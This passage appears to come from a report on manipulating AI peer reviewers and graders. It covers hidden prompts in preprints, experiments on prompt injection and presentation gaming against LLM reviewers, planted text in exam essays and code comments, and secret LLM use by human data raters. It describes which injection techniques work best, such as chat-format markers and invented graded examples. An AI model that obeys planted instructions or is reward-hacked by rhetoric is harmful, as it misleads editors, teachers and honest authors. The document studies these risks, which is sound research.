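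The journal's version of that paper doesn't contain the text box. This fits Lin's suspicion that authors remove prompts before publication, but it doesn't show which version the reviewers saw. The prompt is also worded more carefully than most of the 2025 prompts, since a review with some criticism is less likely to arouse suspicion.

### Were the prompts traps?

An anonymous professor at Waseda University in Japan who co-authored one of the 2025 preprints told Nikkei Asia that the prompt was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The author Mamano interviewed compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who keeps stealing it, which hurts nobody unless someone breaks the rules.

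Some researchers sympathised with the use of hidden prompts. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, wrote the *Ctrl. Alt. Tim* post about the review with ChatGPT's output left in it. He first thought the hidden prompts were brilliant, because reviewers who use AI to write reviews aren't playing fair either.

ICML rejects the argument by comparing the prompt to a bribe. An author who offers a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. The comparison answers the claim that only a dishonest reviewer could trigger the prompt, but it assumes that the author wanted a favourable review, which people who call the prompts traps deny.

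In reply to that denial, Lin argues that a real trap would contain an instruction that was neutral or obviously bad for the author, such as telling the model to review a completely different paper. Teachers who hide instructions in assignments, for example, ask for irrelevant words to appear in the essay. But all 18 prompts asked for praise, acceptance or both.

Mamano asked the interviewed author about using a harmless instruction instead, such as one telling the model to produce a risotto recipe. The author hadn't considered this at the time and would now prefer it, to avoid rejection, but worried that a reviewer who noticed such an obvious trick could easily get around it. Mamano accepts that point. However, a hidden instruction can be inconspicuous without asking for praise. It can make the model include an invented citation, for example. ICML accepts prompts meant only to detect AI use.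 Its organisers used a watermark of this kind themselves, and NeurIPS organisers have also planted hidden prompts in papers.

Asking for praise is also a poor way to catch anyone. The author would have to recognise an unusually kind review as the work of a model and then report it, giving up the benefit. The hot-sauce comparison is also flawed, because the sauce hurts the thief, but the prompt doesn't hurt the reviewer and helps the author at the expense of other authors competing for the same places.

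The trap defence also holds only if the reviewer has broken a rule. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% explicitly prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. At a journal that allows limited use, a hidden prompt can mislead a reviewer who has followed the rules.

Authors may still believe they are defending themselves. The one Mamano interviewed was fairly confident that an LLM had written a review that helped get an earlier paper rejected. The other two reviewers had leaned towards acceptance, and the editors hadn't brought in a replacement reviewer. For someone with that experience, a hidden prompt offers some protection against another harsh LLM review. But it protects bad papers as well as good ones, and it can suppress accurate criticism along with unfair criticism.

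Researchers also disagree about how serious the offence is. Gitanjali Yadav, a biologist at India's National Institute of Plant Genome Research, told *Nature* that it should count as academic misconduct. Lin prefers the milder label "questionable research practice", partly because it doesn't require proof of the author's intent. But Lin thinks institutions could judge a case more severely if they can show that deception affected an editorial decision.

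### What the author stands to gain

Whether a hidden prompt is worth the risk depends on the five links and on the penalty. For one reviewer, the author's expected gain is roughly:

expected gain = (d × r × s × k × u × B) − (c × L)

The first five letters are the chances that the reviewer delegates to a model (d), the planted text reaches the model (r), the text sways the model's answer (s), the reviewer keeps the swayed answer (k), and the institution overlooks it (u). Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. B is the value to the author of a swayed review that gets through, c is the chance that the institution catches the author, and L is the size of the penalty.

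Because the chances multiply, the attack can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is fairly likely to work. If all five chances were 50%, the attack would succeed about 3% of the time. The author can be penalized even if the attack fails, because an institution that scans every file can catch an author whose reviewers never used an LLM. But each additional reviewer gives the prompt another chance to work, while the author risks the penalty only once per paper.

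Whether a hidden prompt helps a paper depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt would sway a review for 5% of papers if nobody looked for it, and that a swayed review raises the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. On average, the prompt then adds one percentage point. Suppose also that the only penalty is immediate rejection. For a paper with a 27% chance of acceptance, about the overall rate at ICML in 2026, the prompt improves the odds only if the chance of getting caught is below about 3.6%. For a weak paper with a 5% chance, the threshold is about 17%. Rejection therefore deters people who submit weak papers least, because those papers would probably be rejected anyway. Retraction, a ban on submitting or public embarrassment would add to the penalty for everyone.

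In 2025, some authors saw no risk in adding a prompt to their papers. The author Mamano interviewed did so without consulting the co-authors, and realised it was a problem only when a conference rejected the paper for "scientific misconduct". The conference's policies hadn't explicitly forbidden it. Copying a line of text takes seconds, so for an author who expects no penalty, even a tiny chance of success makes it seem worthwhile.

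Presentation gaming is rewording or repackaging a document to raise an AI model's rating without changing the document's substance. It carries almost no risk of a penalty, because the text may look like ordinary good writing and, being visible, isn't caught by a scan for hidden text. The text also reaches the model whenever the reviewer uploads the paper, however the software reads the file. The tactic works only if the model responds to the changes and the reviewer accepts the result.

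### How many papers could an attack reach?

ICML's figures give a rough idea of how often a paper with a hidden prompt would reach a reviewer who uses AI. They indicate only how often manipulation would be possible, since most authors presumably plant no prompts. The main track had 90,822 reviews for 23,918 papers, or about four per paper. If each reviewer independently has the same chance p of using an LLM, the chance that at least one of four does is 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

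Under the conservative policy, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted to using an LLM. With that value of p, about 64% of papers would have at least one such reviewer. The watermark flagged only 1.5% of reviews, and in the organisers' tests most models followed the hidden instruction at least 80% of the time. Dividing 1.5% by 80% suggests that about 1.9% of reviews contained pasted output, which would affect about 7% of papers.

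| Measure of LLM use | Rate per reviewer | At least one of four reviewers | Two or more of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, conservative policy | 22.5% | 64% | 22% |
| Watermark, conservative policy | 1.9% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Watermark, permissive policy | 3.6% | 14% | 0.8% |

The last column matters because one favourable review may not be enough to get a paper accepted. If a prompt raises one of four scores by two points, the average rises by only half a point, and the area chair still has three other reviews to consider.

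The 64% figure overstates exposure because the survey counted any use of an LLM. Across both policies, 73.8% of the reviewers who used one had polished their own text, which doesn't require uploading the paper. Many (66.5%) had used one to understand the paper, which often requires uploading it, but an explanation of a proof is less likely than a drafted verdict to carry the author's instruction into the review. The survey also counted reviewers, not reviews. If those who used an LLM did so for only half of their papers, the figure would fall to about 38%. Under-reporting has the opposite effect, but even a complete count would include reviewers who never used a model to judge the paper.

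The 7% figure understates exposure because the watermark is detectable only if two specific phrases remain in the submitted review. A reviewer who uploads the paper to a model and then rewrites its assessment, or takes only its score, will probably drop the phrases but may keep the favourable verdict. Dividing by 80% corrects for models that ignored the watermark, but not for reviewers who edited the output or removed the hidden text first. Reviewers could have done either, since the method was public for almost the entire review period.

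Both calculations also assume that reviewers decide independently whether to use an LLM. If LLM use is concentrated in certain research areas, fewer papers will have at least one AI-using reviewer than the table suggests, but more will have two or three. An author in one of those areas would have a better chance of swaying several reviews with the same hidden text.

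## How well does manipulation of AI reviewers work?

Researchers usually test manipulation by having an AI model review the same paper twice, once as the author wrote it and once with a change meant to raise the score, and comparing the results. These tests assume most of the chain described above, because the model is always asked for a full review and nearly always receives the altered text. They measure how often the text then affects the review. Even a trick that works every time in these tests would have no effect on a paper whose reviewers wrote their own reviews.

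### Hidden instructions

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, by Janis Keuper of Offenburg University, reports the highest success rates. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, each in three versions. One was unaltered, one began with a sentence that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and one began with a sentence that called it bad and asked for low scores. Keuper counted a rating of "borderline accept" or better as an acceptance. By that measure, the conference's human reviewers had accepted 43% of the papers. The table gives the acceptance rates for seven of the models.

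| Model | Unaltered paper | With praise | With criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Five of the ten models accepted at least 99% of the papers with the praise and none with the criticism. Three barely reacted to either, but more than half of their ratings were numbers that the review form doesn't offer, such as 4. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. If so, the resistant models offer little protection in practice, because a reviewer who wants text to paste into a form will choose a model that can fill it in.

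The added sentences had little effect on the models' summaries of the papers, even when they completely changed the scores. A reviewer who checked only the summary against the paper would find nothing wrong.

### Lenient models

The 100% figures partly reflect how high the models' acceptance rates were without any attack. Keuper reports in the abstract that these rates were over 95% "in many models", but in the detailed results only two of the ten exceed 95%. Another two reach 94%, which is still more than twice the human rate. The praise could add at most one percentage point to Mistral Medium's rate, while it added 46 to GPT-5-mini's. Both ended at 100%, so the final figures don't show this difference. The criticism is a better test of influence because a high acceptance rate can fall much further than it can rise.

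Zhu and colleagues, in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, told it to be critical, and gave it a reference paper for each possible score. It still gave the papers an average rating of 6.86 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 5.70. The gap was widest for weak papers. GPT-5-mini gave a rating of at least 5 to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected. Human reviewers had given nearly all the accepted papers at least a 5.

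Some models are harsher than human reviewers. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues tested three older models on 400 papers, half of them accepted. On average, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored papers 0.5 to 1.3 points lower than the human reviewers did, while GPT-4o mini was about as generous as the humans. The researchers had instructed the models to respect the conference's acceptance rate and to reject unsound papers outright, which may explain some of the harshness. The models' scores were also bunched together. In 62.5% of the comparisons, their scores for accepted and rejected papers did not differ statistically significantly, while the human scores always did.

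The reviewer's own instructions to a model can change its ratings more than a crude attack does. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act as the most critical member of a programme committee, the share of ICLR papers it rated 8 fell from 50% to 7%. The average rating fell by about one point, judging from the distributions they report. A widely copied hidden prompt, tested on the same model, raised the average by 0.35 points.

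The leniency of AI reviewers makes manipulation hard to recognise as well as hard to measure. An area chair who sees an AI-written review that is far too kind to a weak paper can't conclude that the author planted hidden text. Leniency also reduces what an author can gain from manipulation. If the model would have recommended acceptance anyway, the hidden text only adds a risk of getting caught.

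### Why the prompts found in real papers did little

The prompts that authors hid in preprints in 2025 seem to have been much weaker than Keuper's results would suggest. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) first tried one of them on GPT-4o, using two papers that ICLR had rejected. The prompt demanded a positive review with no negatives. One paper's average score went from 8.3 out of 10 without the prompt to 8.7 with it, the other's stayed at 8, and GPT-4o still listed weaknesses as before. They then tried five prompts from real preprints on the same two papers and found no measurable effect.

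One reason is that a score of 8 left little room for improvement. But the demand to leave out negatives also failed, even though it had plenty of room to work. When the researchers asked, GPT-4o confirmed that the paper contained a hidden instruction, so it had received the text. Collu and colleagues suggest that the prompts failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request for weaknesses. The prompts also lacked the formatting markers that chat software uses to show where a user's message begins.

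Collu and colleagues avoided the contradiction by writing prompts that posed as additional wishes of the reviewer, and they included such markers. They tested the prompts on 26 rejected papers, with four review requests that working researchers had written for the study. GPT-4o's average score rose from 7.93 to 9.79 with one prompt and to 9.01 with another. On two of the papers, the score from OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, rose from 6.40 to 9.39 and 8.22 with those prompts, respectively. The score from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose less, from 7.23 to 7.78 and 8.19.

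The markers made a large difference in a related test, where hidden text instructed GPT-4o to replace certain letters in its review with lookalikes from another alphabet. GPT-4o did so in at least 90% of reviews when the hidden text included the markers, and in at most 5% when it didn't. This fits the finding, described earlier, that models infer who is speaking from how a passage looks.

These attacks took a lot of trial and error, and the researchers knew which model they were attacking. An author who copies a line from social media hasn't done that testing and doesn't know which model the reviewer will use. But an author with enough time could do the testing, and knowing the model matters less than one might expect. Collu and colleagues put versions of an attack for three different models into the same paper, aiming to stop each model from writing any review. The attack succeeded every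 time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 43% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhu and colleagues also found that specific requests work better than sweeping ones. The sweeping prompt that raised scores by 0.35 left the strengths and weaknesses in the reviews almost unchanged, and repeating it up to nine times in a paper made no real difference. GPT-5-mini gave a perfect score in 30% of cases when a prompt asked for one, and mentioned only one weakness in 30% of cases when a different prompt told it to.

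The 30% rate for perfect scores is probably the cleanest measurement in this research. GPT-5-mini never gave an unaltered paper a 10, so leniency can't explain the perfect scores. But a perfect score is the result a human is most likely to question. A missing weakness is much easier to overlook, so the second prompt may be more useful to a dishonest author, even though the two prompts succeeded equally often.

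An attack can also backfire. Bonifazi and colleagues hid a multi-sentence request for strong acceptance in all 400 papers in their study. With GPT-4o mini, the number of ICLR papers rated 7 doubled. But one paper received a 1, and its review made clear that the model had detected the hidden prompt and lowered the rating because of it.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

Zhu and colleagues' two specific prompts worked less often on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini than on its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini. The older model gave a perfect score in 57% of cases and listed only one weakness in 81%, while the newer model did each in 30%.

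Results for Google's models are less consistent. In the experiment by Bonifazi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to give higher scores to papers with hidden text, while the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no noticeable increase. Yet in Keuper's experiment, the still newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted instruction almost every time, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still accepted 47% of the papers when instructed to give low scores. The way the models received the text may explain the difference. Keuper's main experiment placed the instruction directly in the model's input. In a separate check, ChatGPT picked up white or tiny text from a PDF, but Gemini's web service missed it. Gemini 2.0 Flash may therefore have received the instruction and not followed it, or never received it at all. However, in a test by Collu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect whether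 a certain word appeared in hidden text, so Google's software does read such text at least some of the time.

All four experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would respond to the same prompts. The low failure rates that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that models improved during 2026, though those rates are for different tasks. The crude prompts of 2025 probably work even less often now. Carefully tailored prompts may still work, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings against a current model until one succeeds.

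The newest models also read papers differently from earlier ones. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra reads a paper that a reviewer gives it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex usually extracts the text with a separate tool and passes on only part of a long document, so the model has to request any other pages. A hidden line can survive extraction and still go unread because the model never requested that page.

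### Attacks that hide nothing

Presentation gaming needs no hidden text, so training a model to ignore planted commands doesn't stop it. Four experiments published in 2026 tested how well it works. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstract. Yang, Sha and colleagues, in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, changed the presentation throughout the paper but left the data, figures, equations and proofs alone. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, in *Review Arcade*, made ten rounds of cosmetic edits to papers. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrote papers in opposite directions, for instance to sound bolder or more cautious, to see which kinds of rhetoric matter.

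| Experiment | Papers | AI reviewers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 80 rejected conference papers | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 Mini | About 38% gained significantly |
| Yang and colleagues | Over 500 recent preprints | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5-mini | 75.1% gained at least one point |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 papers on language processing | Qwen3.6-35B | 36% gained, 22% lost |
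| Li, Wang and colleagues | 120 ICLR 2026 submissions | Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Favourable rewrites gained 0.16 points on average |

Li, Zhang and colleagues had a model propose rewordings of conference papers' abstracts, which make up about 3.5% of a paper's text. They collected several AI reviews for each version and kept the one that scored best. This took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. They tried paraphrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the claims. Writing a new one worked best. Where an approach succeeded, the average rating rose by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

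Those gains exclude the papers on which the attack failed. The 38% is also somewhat inflated, because it counts a paper as a success if any of the three approaches produced a statistically significant rise. Each test has about a 5% chance of showing such a rise by luck, so with three attempts, up to 15% of papers could count as successes without any real effect. The 38% is still well above that.

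The attack succeeded most often on papers that the AI reviewer had originally rejected, at a rate above 50%. It did worse on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, succeeding on four with Gemini 3 Flash and one with GPT 5.4 Mini. Li, Zhang and colleagues think this is because the journal's papers are about twice as long, so the abstract makes up a smaller share of the text. By the same reasoning, their main results may overstate the effect on current models, because they removed all appendices before the test, and Ghosh and colleagues found that the latest GPT and Claude models draw about half or more of their criticisms from appendix material.

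The rewording looks more like manipulation than better writing. Reviewers are supposed to reward clarity, but after the rewording, the AI reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation, although the research was the same. The new abstracts also weren't more fluent, at least by the statistical measure the researchers used.

Yang and colleagues got larger gains by editing more of the paper and using the AI reviewer's feedback for up to eight rounds. Scores rose by at least a point for 87.0% of papers with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, 79.8% with Sonnet 4.5 and 58.4% with GPT-5-mini. The average gain across the three was 1.21 points.

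Fine polishing had little effect. The most effective edits changed how a paper described its relation to earlier research or expanded the discussion of its results. The AI reviewer criticised one paper for testing its method on only two datasets. The rewrite called the datasets "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer then repeated that phrase as a strength. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6 with no new experiment.

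Attempts to explain away a weakness were less reliable than attempts to advertise a strength. In almost a third of the editing rounds, the criticism became harsher. The edits overcame many of the models' objections but apparently not all of them, since papers whose main problem was missing experiments stopped improving at a score of around 5.0 to 5.5.

Authors can raise their scores from AI reviewers without intending to manipulate the review. On a subset of the papers, Yang and colleagues also tested an AI agent that repeatedly revised the whole paper, with no aim of gaming the reviewer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, 53.3% of papers gained at least a point, compared with 86.7% for the deliberate attack. Many researchers now ask a chatbot to criticise a draft, fix the problems it identifies and ask again. Some are probably raising their AI scores this way without thinking of it as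 manipulation, and a rule against manipulation would be hard to apply to them.

*Review Arcade*, by Hatzel and colleagues, is useful because it included a control. When the same model scored the unedited papers again, 27% gained and 28% lost, because the model's scores vary from one attempt to the next. After ten rounds of cosmetic editing, 36% gained and 22% lost. The effect is real but small, and the 36% alone would make it look much larger. It was somewhat stronger for rejected papers, of which 42% gained and 19% lost.

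Hatzel and colleagues also tested a version that let the editing model invent evidence. This did no better, with 36% gaining and 28% losing. The model mostly added material about methods instead of fabricating results, and the researchers suspect that its safety training restrained it or that its additions contradicted the rest of the paper.

Li, Wang and colleagues also found a small average effect, but with wide variation. The most effective rewrites emphasised favourable comparisons in the paper's existing evidence, raising scores by 0.29 points on average and by 0.93 in the most responsive combination of models. Other rewrites did nothing or lowered the score. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, favourable changes added 0.33 points with GPT-5 mini as the reviewer and 0.17 with the newer and larger GPT-5.5. This suggests that stronger models may be less affected by such rewriting,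 although it is only one comparison.

They also gave the reviewing models stricter instructions, which lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't make the models consistently less sensitive to rhetoric. A reviewer who tells a chatbot to be strict may therefore still get a review that favours the more persuasively written paper.

Searching for a high score probably explains most of the gap between a gain of 1.21 points and one of 0.16. Yang and colleagues discarded edits that didn't help, whereas Hatzel and colleagues kept edits whether or not the score rose, and Li, Wang and colleagues mainly tested fixed kinds of rewriting. Keeping the best of many attempts can also keep some that scored well by luck. A real author can search in the same way, using their own chatbot as a stand-in for the reviewer's. But the attacker and the reviewer used the same model in Yang and colleagues' main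 experiments, and a real author can only guess which model the reviewer uses. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tried their abstracts on other models, fewer papers gained, though those that did gained about as much as before.

### Do higher AI scores change decisions?

All these success rates describe what an AI model wrote. For the author to benefit, a reviewer has to adopt the model's assessment and an area chair has to act on it. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that inflated AI reviews could turn some rejections into acceptances. Hatzel and colleagues say they can't confirm that edits that make a model's review more favorable would lead people to accept more papers. To find out, researchers would need people to review both the original and the edited version of many papers.

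There is better evidence that AI output reaches the reviews people submit. Ghosh and colleagues took 200 papers with long appendices from each year's ICLR, picked one review of each, and had a model trace every criticism to a section of the paper. In reviews from 2020 to 2024, between 6% and 10% of the criticisms concerned the appendix. The share rose to 11.3% in 2025 and to 27.6% in 2026, just after the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers had current models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, an average of 62% of the criticisms concerned the appendix.

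If about 8% of people's own criticisms still concern the appendix, and 62% of a model's do, models would have to supply a little over a third of all criticisms for the overall share to reach 27.6%. This rough estimate could easily be wrong, since authors may also have moved more important material into their appendices, and the papers with AI reviews had somewhat longer appendices than the sample required for the human ones. But human reviewers had no obvious reason to suddenly become so interested in appendices on their own.

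This doesn't show that planted praise would get through as easily. Reviewers may use a chatbot mainly to find faults. If so, the most effective manipulation would be to make the model leave out a serious fault.

Whether AI use changes acceptance without manipulation is less clear. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than other reviews of the same papers and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%. The ICML experiment, which assigned its two policies at random, found no such difference between them. Reviewers who choose to use AI may differ from others in ways the first analysis couldn't control for. The ICML result averages over all kinds of use, most of which didn't involve asking a model for a score.

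The size of the effects also suggests that manipulation alone would seldom decide a case. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the average score, including failed attacks, rose from between 3.8 and 5.1 to between 5.3 and 6.0, depending on the model. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The typical gain therefore moves a review from rejection to borderline, in only one of the roughly four reviews a paper receives.

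However, a small push can change the outcome in borderline cases, where human decisions are already close to arbitrary. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.26 between the overall scores that different people gave the same paper. They also cite a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers independently, and one rejected about half of those the other accepted. With so much disagreement, a manipulated review could tip a decision without anything looking unusual. The effect of manipulation is also hard to study, because researchers would need many papers to separate it from ordinary disagreement.

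Secrecy matters more at this stage than it did for the model's answer, because an area chair can discount a lenient chatbot's score only if they know a chatbot gave it. But disclosure wouldn't remove the problem everywhere. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that openly used AI reviewers, three LLMs reviewed each submission, and submissions that scored above 4 went on to human experts. An author who gained a point from the models could get through the AI screening before any person had judged the paper.

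## Are teachers, examiners and data raters exposed too?

Students who want better marks have much the same motive as authors who want a paper accepted, and a teacher who gives an essay to a chatbot also gives it any text the student planted to raise the mark. In experiments, such text often raises an AI grader's marks, but teachers seem to delegate marking less often than peer reviewers delegate reviewing. Companies that build AI models pay raters to judge the models' answers, and outsiders have few ways to plant text in what these raters read. The greater danger is that raters use a model to form their judgments without telling the company, which is paying for a person's opinion.

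### How many teachers mark with AI

Most teachers now use AI, mainly to prepare lessons. In the United States, 59% of school educators had used AI tools over the previous year, as Brenan (2026) reports in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*. AIR's infographic *Teaching with AI* (2026) lists grading among American educators' less common uses of AI.

*State of education*, a 2026 survey by the British teachers' union NEU, found that 76% of teachers used AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, but only 7% used it for marking. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* reports a YouGov survey of 1,033 UK teachers, in which 8% of those who used AI marked or graded with it.

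At ICML, about twice that share of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy had an LLM draft part of a review. Some teachers may also delegate judgments without thinking of it as marking. In the YouGov survey, 39% of AI users wrote pupil reports with it. These reports are also assessments, but a pupil can influence the model only if the teacher gives it the pupil's own work.

These figures don't show how many teachers told their students. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 American teachers in February and March 2026, in which 58% had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had, 36% said the guidance encouraged AI grading, 10% said it discouraged it, and the rest said it did neither. So only about 4% of all the teachers surveyed had guidance against marking with AI, and about 15%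 had guidance in favour of it. A teacher who marks with AI and doesn't mention it is therefore probably breaking no rule, unlike a reviewer who uses AI under ICML's ban. Teachers still have a reason to keep quiet, since 62% of the 2,221 adults in a YouGov poll reported by Tes opposed using AI to mark coursework.

### A dispute over feedback

In autumn 2024, a student at Southern New Hampshire University received an A on a three-page essay for an online anthropology course. In the space for comments, she found an exchange with ChatGPT that her professor had posted by mistake, according to The Boston Globe's *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it*. The exchange contained the grading rubric and a request for some "really nice feedback".

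Xataka On's *College Professors Are Using ChatGPT to Generate Classroom Materials and Grade Assignments* describes a student who suspected that her professor hadn't read her essay. The professor replied that they had read it and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university allowed. If so, the use was permitted but undisclosed, and the student couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had influenced her grade or only worded the praise.

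Nobody accused this student of manipulation, but the professor's request would have helped a student who wanted to try it. A teacher who asks an AI for kind feedback wouldn't be surprised to get praise, even if hidden text had caused it. A hidden instruction to give praise would conflict with a peer reviewer's request for weaknesses.

Students who object to undisclosed AI use may not succeed. Fortune (2025) reports that a Northeastern University student filed a formal complaint about a professor's undisclosed use of AI for lecture notes and demanded a refund of just over $8,000. The university refused.

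### Planted text in exam essays

Estonia is moving its national school exams onto computers, which would make machine marking easier. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on essays from a 2024 trial exam. In one test, they added an instruction to give the maximum score to the end of 100 random essays by ninth-grade pupils, then had GPT-4.1 mark each essay on nine criteria.

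The sentence added an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and the largest gain was 16. Without the sentence, GPT-4.1 gave ninth-grade essays an average of just under 18, so if the 100 essays were typical, the sentence added about 70% of the points still available. The grading instructions didn't warn about such text, and Karjus and colleagues expect that a warning, or having a person read the essays, would help.

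Estonia's final exam for older pupils has a safeguard that most teachers' marking lacks. Two examiners mark each essay without seeing each other's score, and the pupil receives the average. If the scores differ by more than 30%, a third examiner reads the essay. Karjus and colleagues suggest that a machine could replace one of the two markers, with a person resolving large differences.

This might not catch a planted sentence. If the 30% refers to the full scale, the threshold is about 8 points out of 27. GPT-4.1 already marked the ninth-grade essays 1.7 points higher than the human markers did, so with the planted sentence its mark would be about 8 points above theirs on average. For many manipulated essays, the difference would fall below the threshold, and the pupil would keep half of the gain. The human marker should notice the sentence unless the pupil has hidden it. But if that marker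 also secretly uses an LLM, both marks may rise together, removing the difference that should trigger a third reading.

### Attacks that work without knowing the questions

An exam candidate doesn't know in advance what the questions will be or which model will mark the answers, so in *You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested planted text that a student could prepare beforehand and reuse. They collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions on artificial intelligence, chemistry, earth science and essay writing, and had five models grade them with and without the text. On average, the mark rose in 56.9% of cases.

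The researchers tried three kinds of text to raise an AI grader's marks. Some were handwritten commands, for example to ignore the rubric. A second LLM wrote others and kept improving them, using only the marks as feedback. The most effective kind consisted only of 32 invented examples in which student answers of any quality received full marks and a favourable explanation. Teachers often give an AI grader real examples to show how strictly to mark, and the invented ones exploit the same mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave higher marks in under 10% of cases with the first two kinds, but was vulnerable to the third.

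The 56.9% figure includes any rise in the mark, however small, so the average change is more informative. Even after the researchers added a warning to the grading instructions, the handwritten commands raised the marks Gemini 3 Flash gave by an average of 32% of the available range. They lowered the marks Claude gave by 3%.

The position of the warning may matter. The researchers measured how much weight Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave each sentence. A warning before the student's answer reduced the weight on the planted command by 54.5%, while two warnings after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%. The researchers didn't find that the warning with the most weight worked best, so making a warning more prominent may not help.

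A separate model that screened the answers for planted text protected the marks better. Even with the best screening model, the invented examples raised marks in about 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the grader. Those rates apply only if the school can work out the correct mark for every answer the screen flags.

A teacher may be able to spot the attack in the AI grader's explanation. Li, Filippov and colleagues found phrases such as "following your updated instruction, I assign a higher score". Someone who copies only the mark into a spreadsheet would miss this.

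### Programs are easier to hide text in

Comments in code are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, so a student can use one to address an AI grader without changing how the program runs. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 such attacks on six models, using a dataset of about 25,000 student submissions. The study chose incorrect programs and counted an attack as successful only if the mark rose by more than 15%.

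The best attack gave the grader the role of a lenient teacher who cares more about encouragement than strict marking. It succeeded in about 88% of cases on average and in 97.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini, and it added about 51 marks out of 100. Most of the other attacks did much less. Across all of them, the average gain was under 5 marks for every model, and one attack lowered Llama 3.2's marks by about 24.

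Teachers of programming can run a student's program to see whether it works, a check that teachers of essay writing lack. In this experiment, 60 of the 100 marks were for correct results in ordinary and unusual cases, which a teacher can test this way. An LLM then has to judge only the other 40 marks, and a comment in the code cannot make a broken program pass the tests.

All three experiments took place in laboratories, and real exams are harder to attack. A candidate who types into a plain text box usually can't hide text by making it white, and would probably run out of time writing out 32 invented examples. Homework that students upload as a file is a much easier target.

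In summer 2026, a professor at Alcorn State University planted a prompt in a midterm exam and caught 32 students using chatbots, as Michelle (2026) reports in *Alcorn State University Professor Catches 32 Students Using AI Chatbots On Midterm*. The prompt exposed students who relied on AI, but it didn't change a grader's judgment.

### Why AI companies pay people to rate answers

AI companies use human opinions to train their models. In the usual method, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The company collects many such choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what people will choose. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers A is:

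P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and if A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. It may also ask people to compare the new version with the old one before release.

A rater might secretly paste both answers into an LLM and click on whichever it recommends. The company then records the LLM's choice as a human preference and trains the reward model on it. This matters most where people and models disagree. For illustration, suppose people choose an honest answer over a flattering one 60% of the time, while the LLM does so only 20% of the time. If a quarter of the ratings come from the LLM, the recorded preferences are evenly split. If more than a quarter do, the reward model learns to favour flattery, even though most people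 wanted honesty.

Companies also openly use LLMs as raters, which is cheaper than paying people. They can compare the models' ratings with human ratings and correct for the differences. If some of the human raters secretly use an LLM, the comparison becomes unreliable, because they appear to agree with the model when they are only repeating it. Secrecy causes this harm even if nobody tries to manipulate the result.

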